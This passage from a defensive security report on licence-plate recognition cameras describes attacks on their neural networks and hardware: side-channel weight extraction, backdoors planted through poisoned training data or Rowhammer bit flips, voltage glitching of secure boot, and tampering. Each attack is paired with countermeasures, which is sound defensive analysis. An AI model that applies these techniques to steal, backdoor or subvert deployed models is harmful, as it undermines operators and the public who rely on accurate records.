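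| Time to align recordings | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

At six minutes each, 9,564 values would take one computer 40 days, and a million would take more than 11 years. The calculations can run in parallel, so a hundred computers could finish the million in about six weeks. On the Orin Nano, deeper layers are harder to recover because each measured total depends on four weights, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations to test.

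The attacker also needs an identical board for practice, the model's architecture and access to the bare electronics. They must know the inputs and, for 8-bit models, choose them. On a plate camera, the inputs are the exact numbers that reach the network after the camera has processed the picture. Someone with enough control of the software to choose these numbers might be able to copy the model file instead, unless the camera keeps the weights in a protected area.

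Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended following its guidelines on preventing physical access, but that advice is of limited use for a camera on a public road.

Horvath and colleagues thought a full extraction was beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. Later work suggests it is harder than they expected. Qaiss and colleagues, whose team includes three of the BarraCUDA researchers, simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher. Making a copy that matched the original's accuracy took 5,000 recordings for an 8-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one, and 200,000 weren't enough for a 21-layer network.

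One reason is that information varies less as it passes through the layers, which leaves less variation for the attacker to measure. Another is rounding in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the next number the chip can store after 8 is 8.0078. Adding either 0.002 or 0.003 to 8 therefore gives 8 again, so two possible weights that produce those values leave the same trace. Integer arithmetic doesn't round sums this way, so cameras that use 8-bit integers wouldn't have this protection, although the reduced variation in deep layers could still hinder an attack.

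With a realistic amount of noise, copying even the first layer took more than ten million recordings. Making an exact copy of a complete, realistic model with this kind of attack remains an unsolved problem. An approximate copy takes far fewer recordings, and Qaiss and colleagues point out that it may be enough to compute adversarial patterns.

Attacks are also improving. *Kraken* extracted weights from a small two-layer network running on the Jetson Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that most demanding models use and that BarraCUDA didn't attack. *Kraken* combines several calculations that use the same weight, which is possible because a filter repeats its multiplications at each position as it moves across the picture. A filter that moves two pixels at a time over fast-alpr's 384 by 384 input would use each weight about 37,000 times per frame.

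*Kraken* also detected emissions through glass from a desktop graphics card running a language model 100 centimetres away, but the weight analysis at that distance was only a proof of concept. A thief with a camera on a workbench is much more likely to use these methods than someone with an antenna beside the pole.

### What the weights add to an attack

With the weights, an attacker can calculate how every pixel affects a score in one backward pass through the network. Without them, he could estimate this by changing one pixel value at a time and observing the score. For fast-alpr's detector, that would take 442,368 extra queries for each adjustment of the pattern, or about 12 hours at ten queries a second. Better estimation methods use fewer queries, but they still require the model's output, which a pole camera doesn't give the attacker.

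An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can test adversarial patterns on it in private and print only the ones that work, so the operator sees no suspicious series of failed attempts. If every camera in a fleet runs the same model, a pattern that works on one may work on all of them.

How much stealing the model raises an attack's success rate depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues' laser and patch attack worked much less often against detectors other than the one used to compute it, and the latency attacks didn't work on other models at all when retested, so theft could turn a failed attack into a successful one. By contrast, Shrestha and colleagues' altered characters misled EasyOCR almost as often as the network they were designed to fool. None of these tests compared the two kinds of attack on a commercial plate camera.

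An attacker might benefit from a side channel even if he can't recover a complete model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* mentions research by Li and Merkel on using power measurements to help adversarial patterns developed on a substitute model transfer better to the original.

An attacker may not need to steal a model that was built from a public one. Many developers start with a published network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. *NeuroDeX* describes an attack by Huang and colleagues that compares models in Android apps with those in TensorFlow Hub, a public library. An attacker who finds the parent model can use it to compute an adversarial pattern, then try that pattern on the fine-tuned version. Some fine-tuning methods change only a small share of the weights, and Horvath and colleagues note in *Kraken* that a side-channel attacker then needs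 to recover only those.

A manufacturer that fine-tunes a public detector should therefore expect attackers to already have a useful approximation of its model. Keeping the weights secret still removes the easiest and most reliable way to compute an adversarial pattern, but the plate checks and training described earlier need to work against an attacker who has the weights.

### Encrypting a model that the camera must use

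If the model file is encrypted and the key is held in hardware rather than beside the file, someone who copies the storage of a switched-off camera gets nothing usable. The camera decrypts the file once, when it starts, so encryption doesn't delay each frame. At an illustrative 100 megabytes a second, decrypting a 20-megabyte model adds 0.2 seconds to start-up.

The processor can't ordinarily compute with encrypted weights, so the decrypted weights must exist somewhere while the camera works. An attacker who controls the running software can copy them from memory without finding the key, as *Mind Your Weight(s)* showed on phones. Memory chips can also keep their contents briefly after losing power. Kurian and colleagues list a "cold boot" attack that used this to recover weights from an Intel accelerator.

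Encryption doesn't stop side-channel attacks either, because the chip calculates with the decrypted weights. Kurian and colleagues cite an attack that recovered the first two layers of a network from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator whose internal design was encrypted.

A thief may not need to extract the model from a stolen camera. If the camera reads plates itself and he can see the results, he can show it pictures and collect its answers. At 30 frames a second, it would supply about 2.6 million answers a day, with no operator to impose a limit. Encrypting each result for the server before it leaves the protected part of the camera would hide the answers from him. Requiring the server's permission before the plate reader starts would also keep him from getting them, but a camera that restarted during a network failure would then stop reading plates.

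### Running the model in a protected area

A trusted execution environment can keep the decrypted weights away from the main operating system, so an intruder who takes over the camera's ordinary software can't simply read them from memory. But these environments usually have little memory and can't use the graphics processor, so running a whole network inside one may be slow.

The acceptable slowdown depends on the camera's computer. On Doubango's figures, its models could run about 10 times slower on the Qualcomm chip and still finish within 33 milliseconds. They could run about 16 times slower on the Jetson Orin board, but only 1.2 times slower on a Raspberry Pi 5. A buyer should therefore ask for the protected model's speed on the actual device, since its speed on a desktop computer is a poor guide.

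A camera could also run the detector normally and protect only the plate reader. If it chose one good crop per vehicle, the reader could take almost two seconds per plate even when cars passed two seconds apart. If it read each plate five times and took a vote, each read could take about 0.4 seconds. The detector would remain exposed, as it was on the stolen Flock unit, but a thief would no longer get the reader's weights, which are needed to compute a white-box impersonation attack on it.

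Other designs split one network, with some layers in the protected area and the rest on the graphics processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) argues that this can be insecure because developers usually train the whole network on private data before choosing which layers to hide. The exposed layers therefore contain some of what the network learned from that data. An attacker can copy those layers, use weights from the public parent model in place of the hidden ones, and train the result on the original's answers. The attacker then starts much closer to the original than someone training a substitute from scratch.

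The paper's alternative, TEESlice, separates the private part before training. A public network, called the backbone, stays unchanged and runs on the graphics processor. The developer trains small additional parts, called slices, on private data, and these run in the protected area. Pruning during training removes slices that contribute little, which keeps the protected part small. *TEESlice* (2024) extends the work on attackers who have the public model.

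The graphics processor must still compute on private intermediate results, so TEESlice hides them with a one-time pad, a random number used only once. In a simplified example, the private value is 7 and a public layer multiplies it by 3. The protected area adds a random 20 and sends 27 to the graphics processor, which returns 81. The protected area then subtracts 3 × 20 to get 21, the correct answer. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so the masked number reveals nothing about the original.

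A compromised graphics processor could return a wrong result, so TEESlice also uses Freivalds' algorithm to check its matrix multiplications. The protected area checks a claimed product C of matrices A and B by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product in the ordinary way. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million.

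For a plate camera, TEESlice would protect the manufacturer's private training better than it would protect against adversarial patterns. The attacker still knows the public backbone, and a pattern that disrupts the backbone might also disrupt the complete model. A developer would have to test whether this happens before relying on the hidden slices to defend against altered plates.

### Changing and marking copies

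Many side-channel defences need hardware changes that developers can't make to the Edge TPU. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) instead train several versions of each layer, and the chip selects one at random for each picture. The chip's emissions then match any single set of weights less closely. In the defence's most varied setting, leakage from most of a network fell below the usual detection threshold, and accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent.

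The leakage test compares recordings made with a fixed input and with random inputs:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

The μ values are the average signals, the σ² values are their variances and the N values are the numbers of recordings. A t-score beyond 4.5 in either direction suggests a leak. Varying the weights increases the variances, which brings the score closer to zero. But if an attacker collects four times as many recordings of each kind, the score doubles. A score between −4.5 and 4.5 therefore doesn't rule out a leak that an attacker could find with more recordings.

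Model size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. If two versions doubled the total time, the Qualcomm chip would take 6.4 milliseconds per frame and the Raspberry Pi would take 54 milliseconds. The defence does not protect against file copying, since the thief would get every version.

A manufacturer could also give each camera a different variant of the model. Two interchangeable versions of each of 17 layers would allow 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, enough to give each camera in a fleet of 100,000 its own. This would add no time per frame, and the manufacturer could trace a leaked model to its camera. It might also make a pattern computed on one camera less effective on another, but Kurian and colleagues didn't test that, and versions trained together on the same pictures may well share weaknesses. The manufacturer would also have to test and update many variants.

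A watermark helps prove that a model is a copy. The developer trains the network to give particular wrong answers to a few secret pictures and later tries those pictures on a suspected copy. If an unrelated model had a 1 per cent chance of giving each chosen answer independently, five matches would happen by chance once in ten billion tests. The watermark adds no processing time per frame, but the developer needs a way to query the suspected copy, and whoever has the copy may weaken the watermark by training the model further.

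This can help against a competitor that sells the stolen model, but not against somebody who uses it at home to compute patterns, because the owner will never get to test that copy. The secret pictures also need careful design. If one could appear on a real plate, anybody who discovered it could make the camera record the false number that the manufacturer had trained it to read.

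## Protecting firmware, keys, updates and records

Encrypting a camera's models and footage helps only if the camera gives the key to approved software and nothing else. A hardened camera enforces this from the moment it powers on by having each piece of software check the next before running it. A flaw in an early check undermines everything after it, and even when every check works, the model can still misread a plate.

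### From power-on to the first upload

When an NVIDIA Jetson board starts, for example, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program inside the chip that nobody can change after manufacture. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, the boot ROM checks the next program's signature against a key in write-once fuses. The camera maker sets these fuses and keeps the matching private key, which it uses to sign its software.

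Secure boot stops a thief from replacing the start-up software, because they can't produce a valid signature. It works only after the manufacturer has set the fuses. OE4T, a project that maintains software for Jetson boards, warns that this can be done only once and that a mistake can leave the board permanently unable to start. A cautious manufacturer may therefore be tempted to ship cameras without secure boot.

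In secure boot, the boot ROM checks the first program's signature, and each approved program checks the next, up to the core of the operating system. This stops altered code at every stage, but not a bug in genuine code, because a signature shows only who approved a file.

The rest of the system is too large to check in full at every start, so the camera can use a tree of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all. A system image of one gibibyte has 262,144 blocks of four kibibytes. With 32-byte hashes, 2,048 blocks hold their hashes, another 16 hold the hashes of those 2,048, and one last block holds the hashes of the 16. The maker signs the hash of that last block. When the camera reads a block for the first time, it checks only the path from that block to the top. This stops malware from hiding in a system file and surviving a restart. It doesn't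 stop malware that stays in memory, and it can't cover settings or recordings, which have to change.

The camera can now unlock its storage. Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, which the security firm ONEKEY published in September 2026, explains how a Jetson does this. The start-up software requests a passphrase from a small program in the trusted execution environment, unlocks the disk and then closes that program so later software can't request it too. This keeps the key apart from the data, whereas the stolen Flock camera stored them together. But once the disk is unlocked, any program with sufficient rights can read the files on it.

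Each camera needs its own identity to connect to the server. Axis, a Swedish camera maker, puts a certificate in each device at the factory and keeps the keys in tamper-protected hardware. Someone who opens one of these cameras gets no secret that works for the others, but a stolen camera still has a valid identity.

Remote attestation lets the server check what software the camera started. As each component loads, the camera updates a protected register:

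new value = H(old value, H(component))

H is the hash function, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. The server sends a random number, and the camera signs it together with the register's value so that an attacker cannot replay an old answer. The server can then refuse a camera that runs altered or outdated software, as long as someone keeps its list of acceptable values current. This check does not detect changes made in memory after start-up.

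The server should let the camera upload its own reads and fetch updates, but not search the database. This limits what an intruder can do with one camera's login, although they could still upload false reads under that camera's name.

### A stolen storage chip and a stolen camera

A thief who cuts the power, removes the storage chip and connects it to a computer can read the start-up software, which has to run before the disk is unlocked. The models, clips and logs are encrypted. If the thief alters the start-up software and puts the chip back, the camera will not start, so the attack succeeds in disrupting it. The thief can also keep a copy of the encrypted data in the hope that somebody later finds a way to extract the key.

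If a thief takes the whole camera with its battery connected, the disk is already unlocked. Switching the camera off wouldn't change much, because it has to unlock its own disk after a power cut, when nobody is there to type a password. It will do the same when the thief turns it back on.

The thief still needs a way into the running system, such as an open debug port, a software flaw or access to the memory chips. NVIDIA's *Jetson Linux 35.2.1* lists memory encryption on Orin boards, which makes it harder to get data from the chips. Closing every route may stop the thief from getting any files, but they can still hold a printed plate in front of the lens, and the camera will upload the false sighting as a genuine record.

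The server has to prevent this by cancelling the camera's access. If cameras send a message every two minutes and the server suspends any camera that misses three, a camera that goes silent loses access within about six minutes. A camera that keeps its mobile connection won't miss any messages, so the server also needs to detect when a camera has moved or its view has changed.

### Changing what the model does

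An attacker who can write to the camera's storage may replace the model file. A crude replacement reads plates badly, so the operator will probably notice. A backdoored model is harder to detect because it works normally until a picture contains a particular mark, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. A backdoor in the plate reader could make it read any plate with a certain sticker beside it as one fixed number, and a backdoor in the detector could make it ignore the car.

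An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds pictures that contain the trigger and labels them all with the chosen answer, so the network learns to link the two alongside its normal task. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor, because none of the test pictures contains the trigger.

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoning a model during training as less practical than changing a finished one, because the attacker needs access to the training process and the developer can inspect the data. That is reasonable for a company that trains everything itself, but less convincing for makers of plate readers, who may start from a public model or buy labelled pictures from a contractor. Secure boot doesn't block a poisoned model, because the manufacturer will sign it.

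### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model after the camera has checked and loaded it. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in nearby rows enough to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This attack, called Rowhammer, is a form of fault injection that needs only software.

A single bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store fractions. A 32-bit weight has the value

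(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The weight 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.5. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent makes it 127, and the weight becomes 1.5. Flipping the highest bit makes it 254, and the weight becomes about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which can wreck the network.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) shows that flipping a single bit in a graphics card's memory can ruin an image classifier's accuracy. The researchers found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and tried four of them on five classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the top bit of a weight's exponent, and either one cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. The other two had almost no effect. The researchers didn't know in advance which weight they would hit, so they made up to 50 attempts per model,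 which took about half an hour. With one of the damaging flips, the average loss of accuracy passed 99 per cent after eight attempts.

That kind of disruption is easy to notice. The OneFlip attack by Li and colleagues instead plants a backdoor. The attacker finds a weight in the last layer that can change moderately without affecting normal results, then computes a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight. In the paper's example, the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10 and flipping one bit raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, so the contribution to the attacker's chosen answer rises from 0.075 to 15.

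The attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time on average and cost 0.06 percentage points of normal accuracy. The researchers found 22,918 flippable bits on two desktop computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4. Their results for German traffic signs show how much the flip adds to an ordinary adversarial pattern:

| Attack on the traffic-sign model | Chosen answer returned |
|---|---|
| OneFlip's trigger without the flipped bit | 4.6% |
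| One adversarial pattern computed for all images | 28.5% |
| OneFlip's trigger with the flipped bit | 99.4% |

These triggers were digital, so a printed one would probably do worse. In models quantised to 8-bit whole numbers, one flip can't change a weight as much, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) still reports 98.9 per cent average attack success on such models, with no average loss of accuracy.

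Real memory is harder to attack than these figures imply. Hammering a row can also flip bits the attacker didn't target, and *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that earlier backdoor attacks were unreliable because they ignored this. A result from one memory chip may not apply to another. An attacker can get around this by measuring the chip first and designing the backdoor for it, but would then have to repeat the work for each camera.

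*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) reports the test closest to an edge device, an attack on an Intel desktop processor that shares its memory with a built-in graphics processor, as a Jetson does. The backdoors worked 88.9 per cent of the time, and the altered models were 86.3 per cent accurate on normal images. The attacker had to run a program on the same machine, profile its memory and pause the victim's software twice. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack on a Jetson.

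Flipped bits are less of a danger to a plate camera than these success rates suggest, because an intruder who can already run and pause programs on the device will usually find it easier to change the text of a plate read. The attack is more useful to someone who controls only a minor app on the camera, or to a customer who shares a server's graphics card with a plate-reading service. Lin and colleagues say that giving each customer a separate part of the card's memory, or a whole card, prevents the attack they demonstrated.

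Error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and used about 6.5 per cent of the memory. ECC was an adequate defence in 2025 but no longer is. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, including some double and triple flips close enough together to defeat the correction. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each requiring a reset. They also gained full control of the system. If each recovery took 20 minutes, as it can in the cloud, the card would be out of service for a quarter of the time.

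### Signed models and updates

A manufacturer can sign the model in the same way as the other software. Each time the camera loads the model, it hashes the file and doesn't run it if the signature doesn't match. If the camera can hash 500 megabytes a second, for example, hashing a 20-megabyte model takes 40 milliseconds. The signature should also cover the list of characters and the confidence threshold, since changing either can change the plate readings even if the model's weights stay the same.

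To catch changes in memory, the camera has to repeat the check while it runs. Hashing the whole model for every frame would take longer than the 33-millisecond latency budget. Hashing half a megabyte per frame takes about one millisecond and covers the model every 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds. A flipped bit could still affect a car that passed between two checks. The check also has to cover the program that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a bit in that program instead of in the weights and evaded every known defence, mostly because those defences covered only the model.

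Old software versions still have valid signatures, so without rollback protection an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw and exploit it. NVIDIA defines rollback protection as preventing a system from returning to an earlier version. The camera refuses any version below a stored minimum, which can only increase. This minimum must be stored where a thief can't replace it with an old copy. Some storage chips have a small area for this purpose, which accepts a change only with a secret key and the current value of a counter.

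Updates can do more damage than attackers. A common precaution is to keep two copies of the system, install the update on the idle one and switch back if the update fails. The camera should raise the minimum software version it accepts only after the new software has started and read a test plate, because otherwise it would reject the fallback copy. This method uses twice the storage and requires one restart, during which the camera misses a few cars.

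Manufacturers also release updates to a few cameras first. If an update breaks one camera in 500, a trial on 100 cameras has an 18 per cent chance of including a broken one, while a trial on 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance. If the update contains a new model, the trial should include different roads and weather, since a camera can start normally and still misread plates at dusk. Waiting is risky when the update fixes a security flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw while most cameras still have it.

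### How secure boot fails

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of voltages. If the supply drops briefly, the processor may skip an instruction. If that instruction would have rejected software with a bad signature, the software runs. Causing such a drop deliberately is a form of fault injection called voltage glitching. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used it on the Tegra X2, the processor in NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, with cheap and easily available equipment. Their glitch reactivated a bootloader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables in finished products. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges and extract the boot ROM and the keys that decrypt later start-up software.

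The previous chip, the Tegra X1, had the same weakness. Several researchers had used glitches to skip the instruction that hides the boot ROM from later software, and others had skipped the signature check.

A glitch that rarely works can still succeed quickly if an attacker can repeat it fast enough. One that succeeds 1 per cent of the time takes about a second at 100 attempts a second, while one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time takes about three seconds at three attempts a second. A designer can make the chip check the signature twice. If each check independently fails 1 per cent of the time, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts, which still takes less than an hour on average at three attempts a second. Random delays between the checks make the glitch harder to time, and a limit on rapid restarts reduces the number of attempts.

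The effect lasts for one start, but Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide a circuit in the device to repeat it. They add that firmware patches can't easily prevent the attack. NVIDIA confirmed the weakness in the X2 and earlier chips and said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The study tested the X2, so a buyer of a camera with a newer chip can't use it to confirm NVIDIA's claim.

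Bugs in signed start-up software have been a more frequent problem on recent Jetson boards. The table draws on Kaiser, an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025), AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026).

| Published | Flaw | Severity | Fixed in Jetson Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Recovery mode on AGX Orin loads untrusted code | High | Update released |
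| October 2025 | Faulty authentication in Orin start-up software | Not given by AhnLab | 35.6.3 |
| March 2026 | Start-up software accepts harmful commands | 7.6, high | 35.6.4 and 36.5 |
| March 2026 | Program that supplies the disk key stays available | 5.2, medium | Not given by CERT.hr |
| September 2026 | Start-up script gives full control before the disk-key program closes | 7.0, high | 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 |

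At least four of these five require physical access, which a thief has. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also lists a 2026 flaw in which the system could start with an insecure default and disclose encrypted data.

The September flaw affects Xavier, Orin and Thor boards and shows why a valid signature isn't enough. A genuine NVIDIA script handled an unsigned setting unsafely, so someone with physical access to the device could take control early in start-up and obtain the disk key. Secure boot didn't prevent this because the script passed its check. Kaiser reported the flaw in May 2026, but the 38.x versions had no fix when he published it on 3 September. He still considers NVIDIA's disk encryption design sound, but warns that a manufacturer must set its own key in the fuses, because an attacker can replace the contents of the protected key store on a board that uses the default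 key.

These advisories do not cover cameras with other chips, such as the Qualcomm processor in the stolen Flock unit. A buyer needs to know which chip and software version a camera contains, and who will supply the fixes.

An attacker with a leaked signing key can sign any firmware, and secure boot will accept it. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys for signing its firmware. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by keeping its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. NVIDIA has supported these modules for signing Jetson start-up software since version 36.4.4. The manufacturer should also require two people to approve each signature, since an intruder in its network could otherwise submit a malicious file for signing. Jetson boards can revoke a signing key, but an offline camera won't receive the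 instruction.

An open debug port lets an attacker bypass many of these protections, as the Flock findings showed. The manufacturer can disable the port permanently, though that makes faults harder to diagnose. Some chips can instead open the port only for an engineer with a signed authorisation for that device.

### Detecting an opened case

A switch under the cover is the simplest way to detect that somebody has opened a camera. A thief who knows where the switch is can drill through the case instead. A mesh of fine wires around the electronics detects drilling, because a broken or shorted wire changes the current. Seals don't detect opening or drilling, but they leave evidence for a technician who knows what an intact seal looks like.

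When the camera detects tampering, it should erase the storage key. Overwriting 64 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second would take about 11 minutes, while erasing a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second and makes all the encrypted data unreadable. The camera must also cut power to its main memory, which contains decrypted data, and the detection circuit must keep working after a thief cuts the main supply.

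The camera needs a battery to detect tampering while its main power is off. A coin cell with a capacity of 225 milliamp-hours could last about 8.6 years powering a switch circuit that draws 3 microamps, or 1.3 years powering a mesh circuit that draws 20 microamps. Cold shortens both times. A technician has to replace the cell before it runs out, because without it the camera either loses its keys or stops detecting tampering.

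False triggers may cost more than the hardware. Wind, passing lorries, corrosion and expansion in the sun can all set off a tamper switch. If each camera had one false trigger in 20 years, a fleet of 100,000 would have 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day, and each might need a visit. Technicians also have to open cameras for repairs. A sensible design lets the server authorise each repair for a limited time, sends an alert when a switch moves slightly, and erases keys only when two sensors detect tampering. Waiting for the second sensor gives a careful thief a little more time.

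FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic equipment, has four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components, with no special protection against opening |
| 2 | An opaque case that shows evidence of tampering, or pick-resistant locks on covers |
| 3 | A strong case or hard coating, erasure of keys when somebody opens a cover, and protection or testing against extreme voltage and temperature |
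| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction with immediate erasure, and active protection against abnormal conditions and fault injection |

The certificate covers a defined cryptographic module, which is often one chip. A camera can contain a Level 3 chip in an ordinary plastic box, and its decrypted footage and plate-reading model will be outside the certified module. When a supplier quotes a level, the buyer should ask which parts of the camera it covers.

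Level 4 would rarely be worth the cost for a pole-mounted camera. If the camera stores little and has its own credentials, a cover switch, an alert and quick cancellation of those credentials on the server are probably enough. A camera that holds a hot list and a valuable model justifies automatic key erasure as well.

### Signed video and plate records

A camera's records also need protection after they leave it. Axis' *Signed Video* describes a feature that lets a viewer check whether anybody has changed the footage since it left the camera. Each camera signs its footage with its own key. Operators have to switch the feature on for a channel or stream, so footage from an Axis camera may be unsigned.

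ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for security cameras, is preparing a common method for all manufacturers. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* says that it expects to publish the final version at the end of 2026. Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera hashes each piece of encoded video. It combines most of these hashes with that of the first picture in the group, which is a complete image on which the later ones depend:

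hash(F) = H(H(first picture), H(F))

The camera hashes each frame, then signs a list of the hashes for each group of frames, along with the hash of the first frame in the previous group. If somebody alters or removes a frame, or changes the order of the groups, the check fails. At 30 frames a second and 32 bytes per hash, the list adds about 7.7 kilobits a second, or 0.2 per cent of a four-megabit stream, before counting signatures and certificates. The camera continues encoding while it signs, and inserts the signature a little later.

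According to the specification, anyone can strip out the signatures and leave ordinary unsigned video, so an investigator has to know whether the camera was supposed to sign it. The method also covers only H.264 and H.265 video, so a plate camera that uploads still pictures needs another method for them.

The add-on's signature proves only that nobody has manipulated the video since the camera transmitted it, which matches the guarantee in ONVIF's specification. In its explanations of the add-on, ONVIF wrongly claims that the signature proves the video is unaltered since it left the sensor. The camera signs the video after encoding it, so malware inside the camera or radio interference can change the picture before it is signed.

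A signed plate record should contain the text, the time, the camera's identity, the confidence scores, the software and model versions, and the hash of the picture. Otherwise somebody could attach a genuine read to a different car. To reveal missing records, the camera can link each one to the last:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Removing a record from the middle breaks the hash chain, but removing the newest records doesn't, so the server should regularly save the latest hash where the camera's operator can't change it. A 64-byte signature and a 32-byte hash per record add only about 317 kilobytes to a day's 3,300 records.

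The hash chain creates a problem when the operator has to delete the reads of innocent drivers. The operator can delete the text and keep the hash, but the hash may reveal the plate. An attacker who knew the other details in the record and could test 100 million hashes a second could try all 1.19 billion combinations in the current British format in about 12 seconds. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, then deleting that number with the text.

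A valid signature does not prove that a read is correct. The camera also signs misreads caused by SPAR's printed rim and correct reads of cloned plates, and a thief with a working camera can get a valid signature for a photograph. A court can rely on the signature to rule out later editing of the file, but it needs the picture and other evidence to decide whether the car was there.

### Delay and remaining risk

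Prompt software updates and separate credentials for each camera deserve funding first. Updates fix the flaws that researchers have published, and separate credentials limit what an attacker can learn from one stolen camera. Almost none of these measures reduces the time available for reading plates. The delays below are estimated from the arithmetic above, except for the ECC figure, which was measured on a workstation card.

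| Measure | Attack stopped | Delay added | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Replaced start-up software | At start-up only | Bugs in signed code, glitches, leaked keys |
| Verified system image | Lasting changes to system files | About 8 microseconds per new block | Malware in memory |
| Encrypted storage with controlled key release | Reading a removed storage chip | Slightly slower storage | A running camera that the thief can break into |
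| Own identity and remote attestation | Posing as another camera; altered start-up software | None per frame | A stolen camera in working order; changes after start-up |
| Signed model with rollback protection | Replaced or outdated models | About 40 ms when loading | Poisoned training data |
| Repeated checks in memory | Altered weights and program code | About 1 ms per frame | Cars that pass between checks |
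| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | 3–10% longer processing | Several flips close together |
| Tamper switch and key erasure | Opening the case to copy data | None | Drilling, flat batteries, false triggers |
| Signed video and records | Later editing of files | None if signing runs in parallel | Staged scenes, misreads, stripped signatures |

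## Testing, human checks and legal requirements

Buyers of plate cameras often see a single accuracy figure without a clear explanation of what it measures. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, reports a company figure of 93 per cent capture accuracy across 20 billion vehicles a month. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* says Flock claims 99 per cent. Both figures could be true, because a camera that finds 94 per cent of plates and correctly reads 99 per cent of those would record 93 per cent of vehicles correctly.

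Even a clearly defined average accuracy can be high when a camera performs poorly in some conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of traffic passes in good conditions, where the camera reads 99.9 per cent of plates correctly, and the rest passes on wet nights, where it reads 82 per cent correctly. Its overall accuracy is still 99 per cent. Attacks also have little effect on the average. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried a pattern that always made the camera misread its plate, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.01 percentage points. The average doesn't measure delay, tampering or model theft.

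### Tests before purchase

The buyer should count whole vehicle passes, because each pass produces one record. A person has to read the plates independently, and a second camera or an observer has to count the vehicles. Otherwise, the results will omit plates that the detector missed.

If a camera makes no errors in n independent passes, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 passes without an error. Showing this for each combination of three kinds of light and three speed ranges takes about 2,700 passes. Testing at different distances doesn't require more passes, since each car appears in frames at many distances.

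| Test | Method | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | Compare records with a person's readings in each combination of light and speed | Correct, wrong and missing records for each combination; correct reads per frame by distance |
| Disruption | Drive cars with altered plates past the camera on a closed road | Share of passes with a wrong or missing record |
| Impersonation | Repeat with target numbers that differ from the real one in one, two and more characters | Share of passes recorded under the target number |
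| Delay | Replay the busiest traffic, then add images designed to overload the software | Longest time from pass to stored record; vehicles lost |
| Tampering | Cover, blur and slightly turn the camera, by day and at night | Time until a person learns of the fault; false alarms per camera |
| Theft | Give an independent laboratory two cameras set up for service | Images, models and keys recovered; whether one camera's secrets work on the other |

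For the disruption and impersonation tests, the testers should have the model's weights and a description of its defences, so that they can mount adaptive attacks. They also need to drive the same car past the camera with a bare plate and with a plain border, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the border. They should report how long they spent looking for a working pattern.

In the delay test, the testers should record the longest delay as well as the average. A device that takes 30 milliseconds for each of 99 frames and three seconds for the next averages about 60 milliseconds per frame, but a car can pass during those three seconds. The testers should repeat the test with full storage and no network connection, since both conditions can occur without an attack.

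The tampering test should measure how long it takes for a person to learn of the fault. If software detects a covered lens at noon but nobody reads the alarm until 7 p.m., a camera that averages 3,300 vehicles a day misses about 960.

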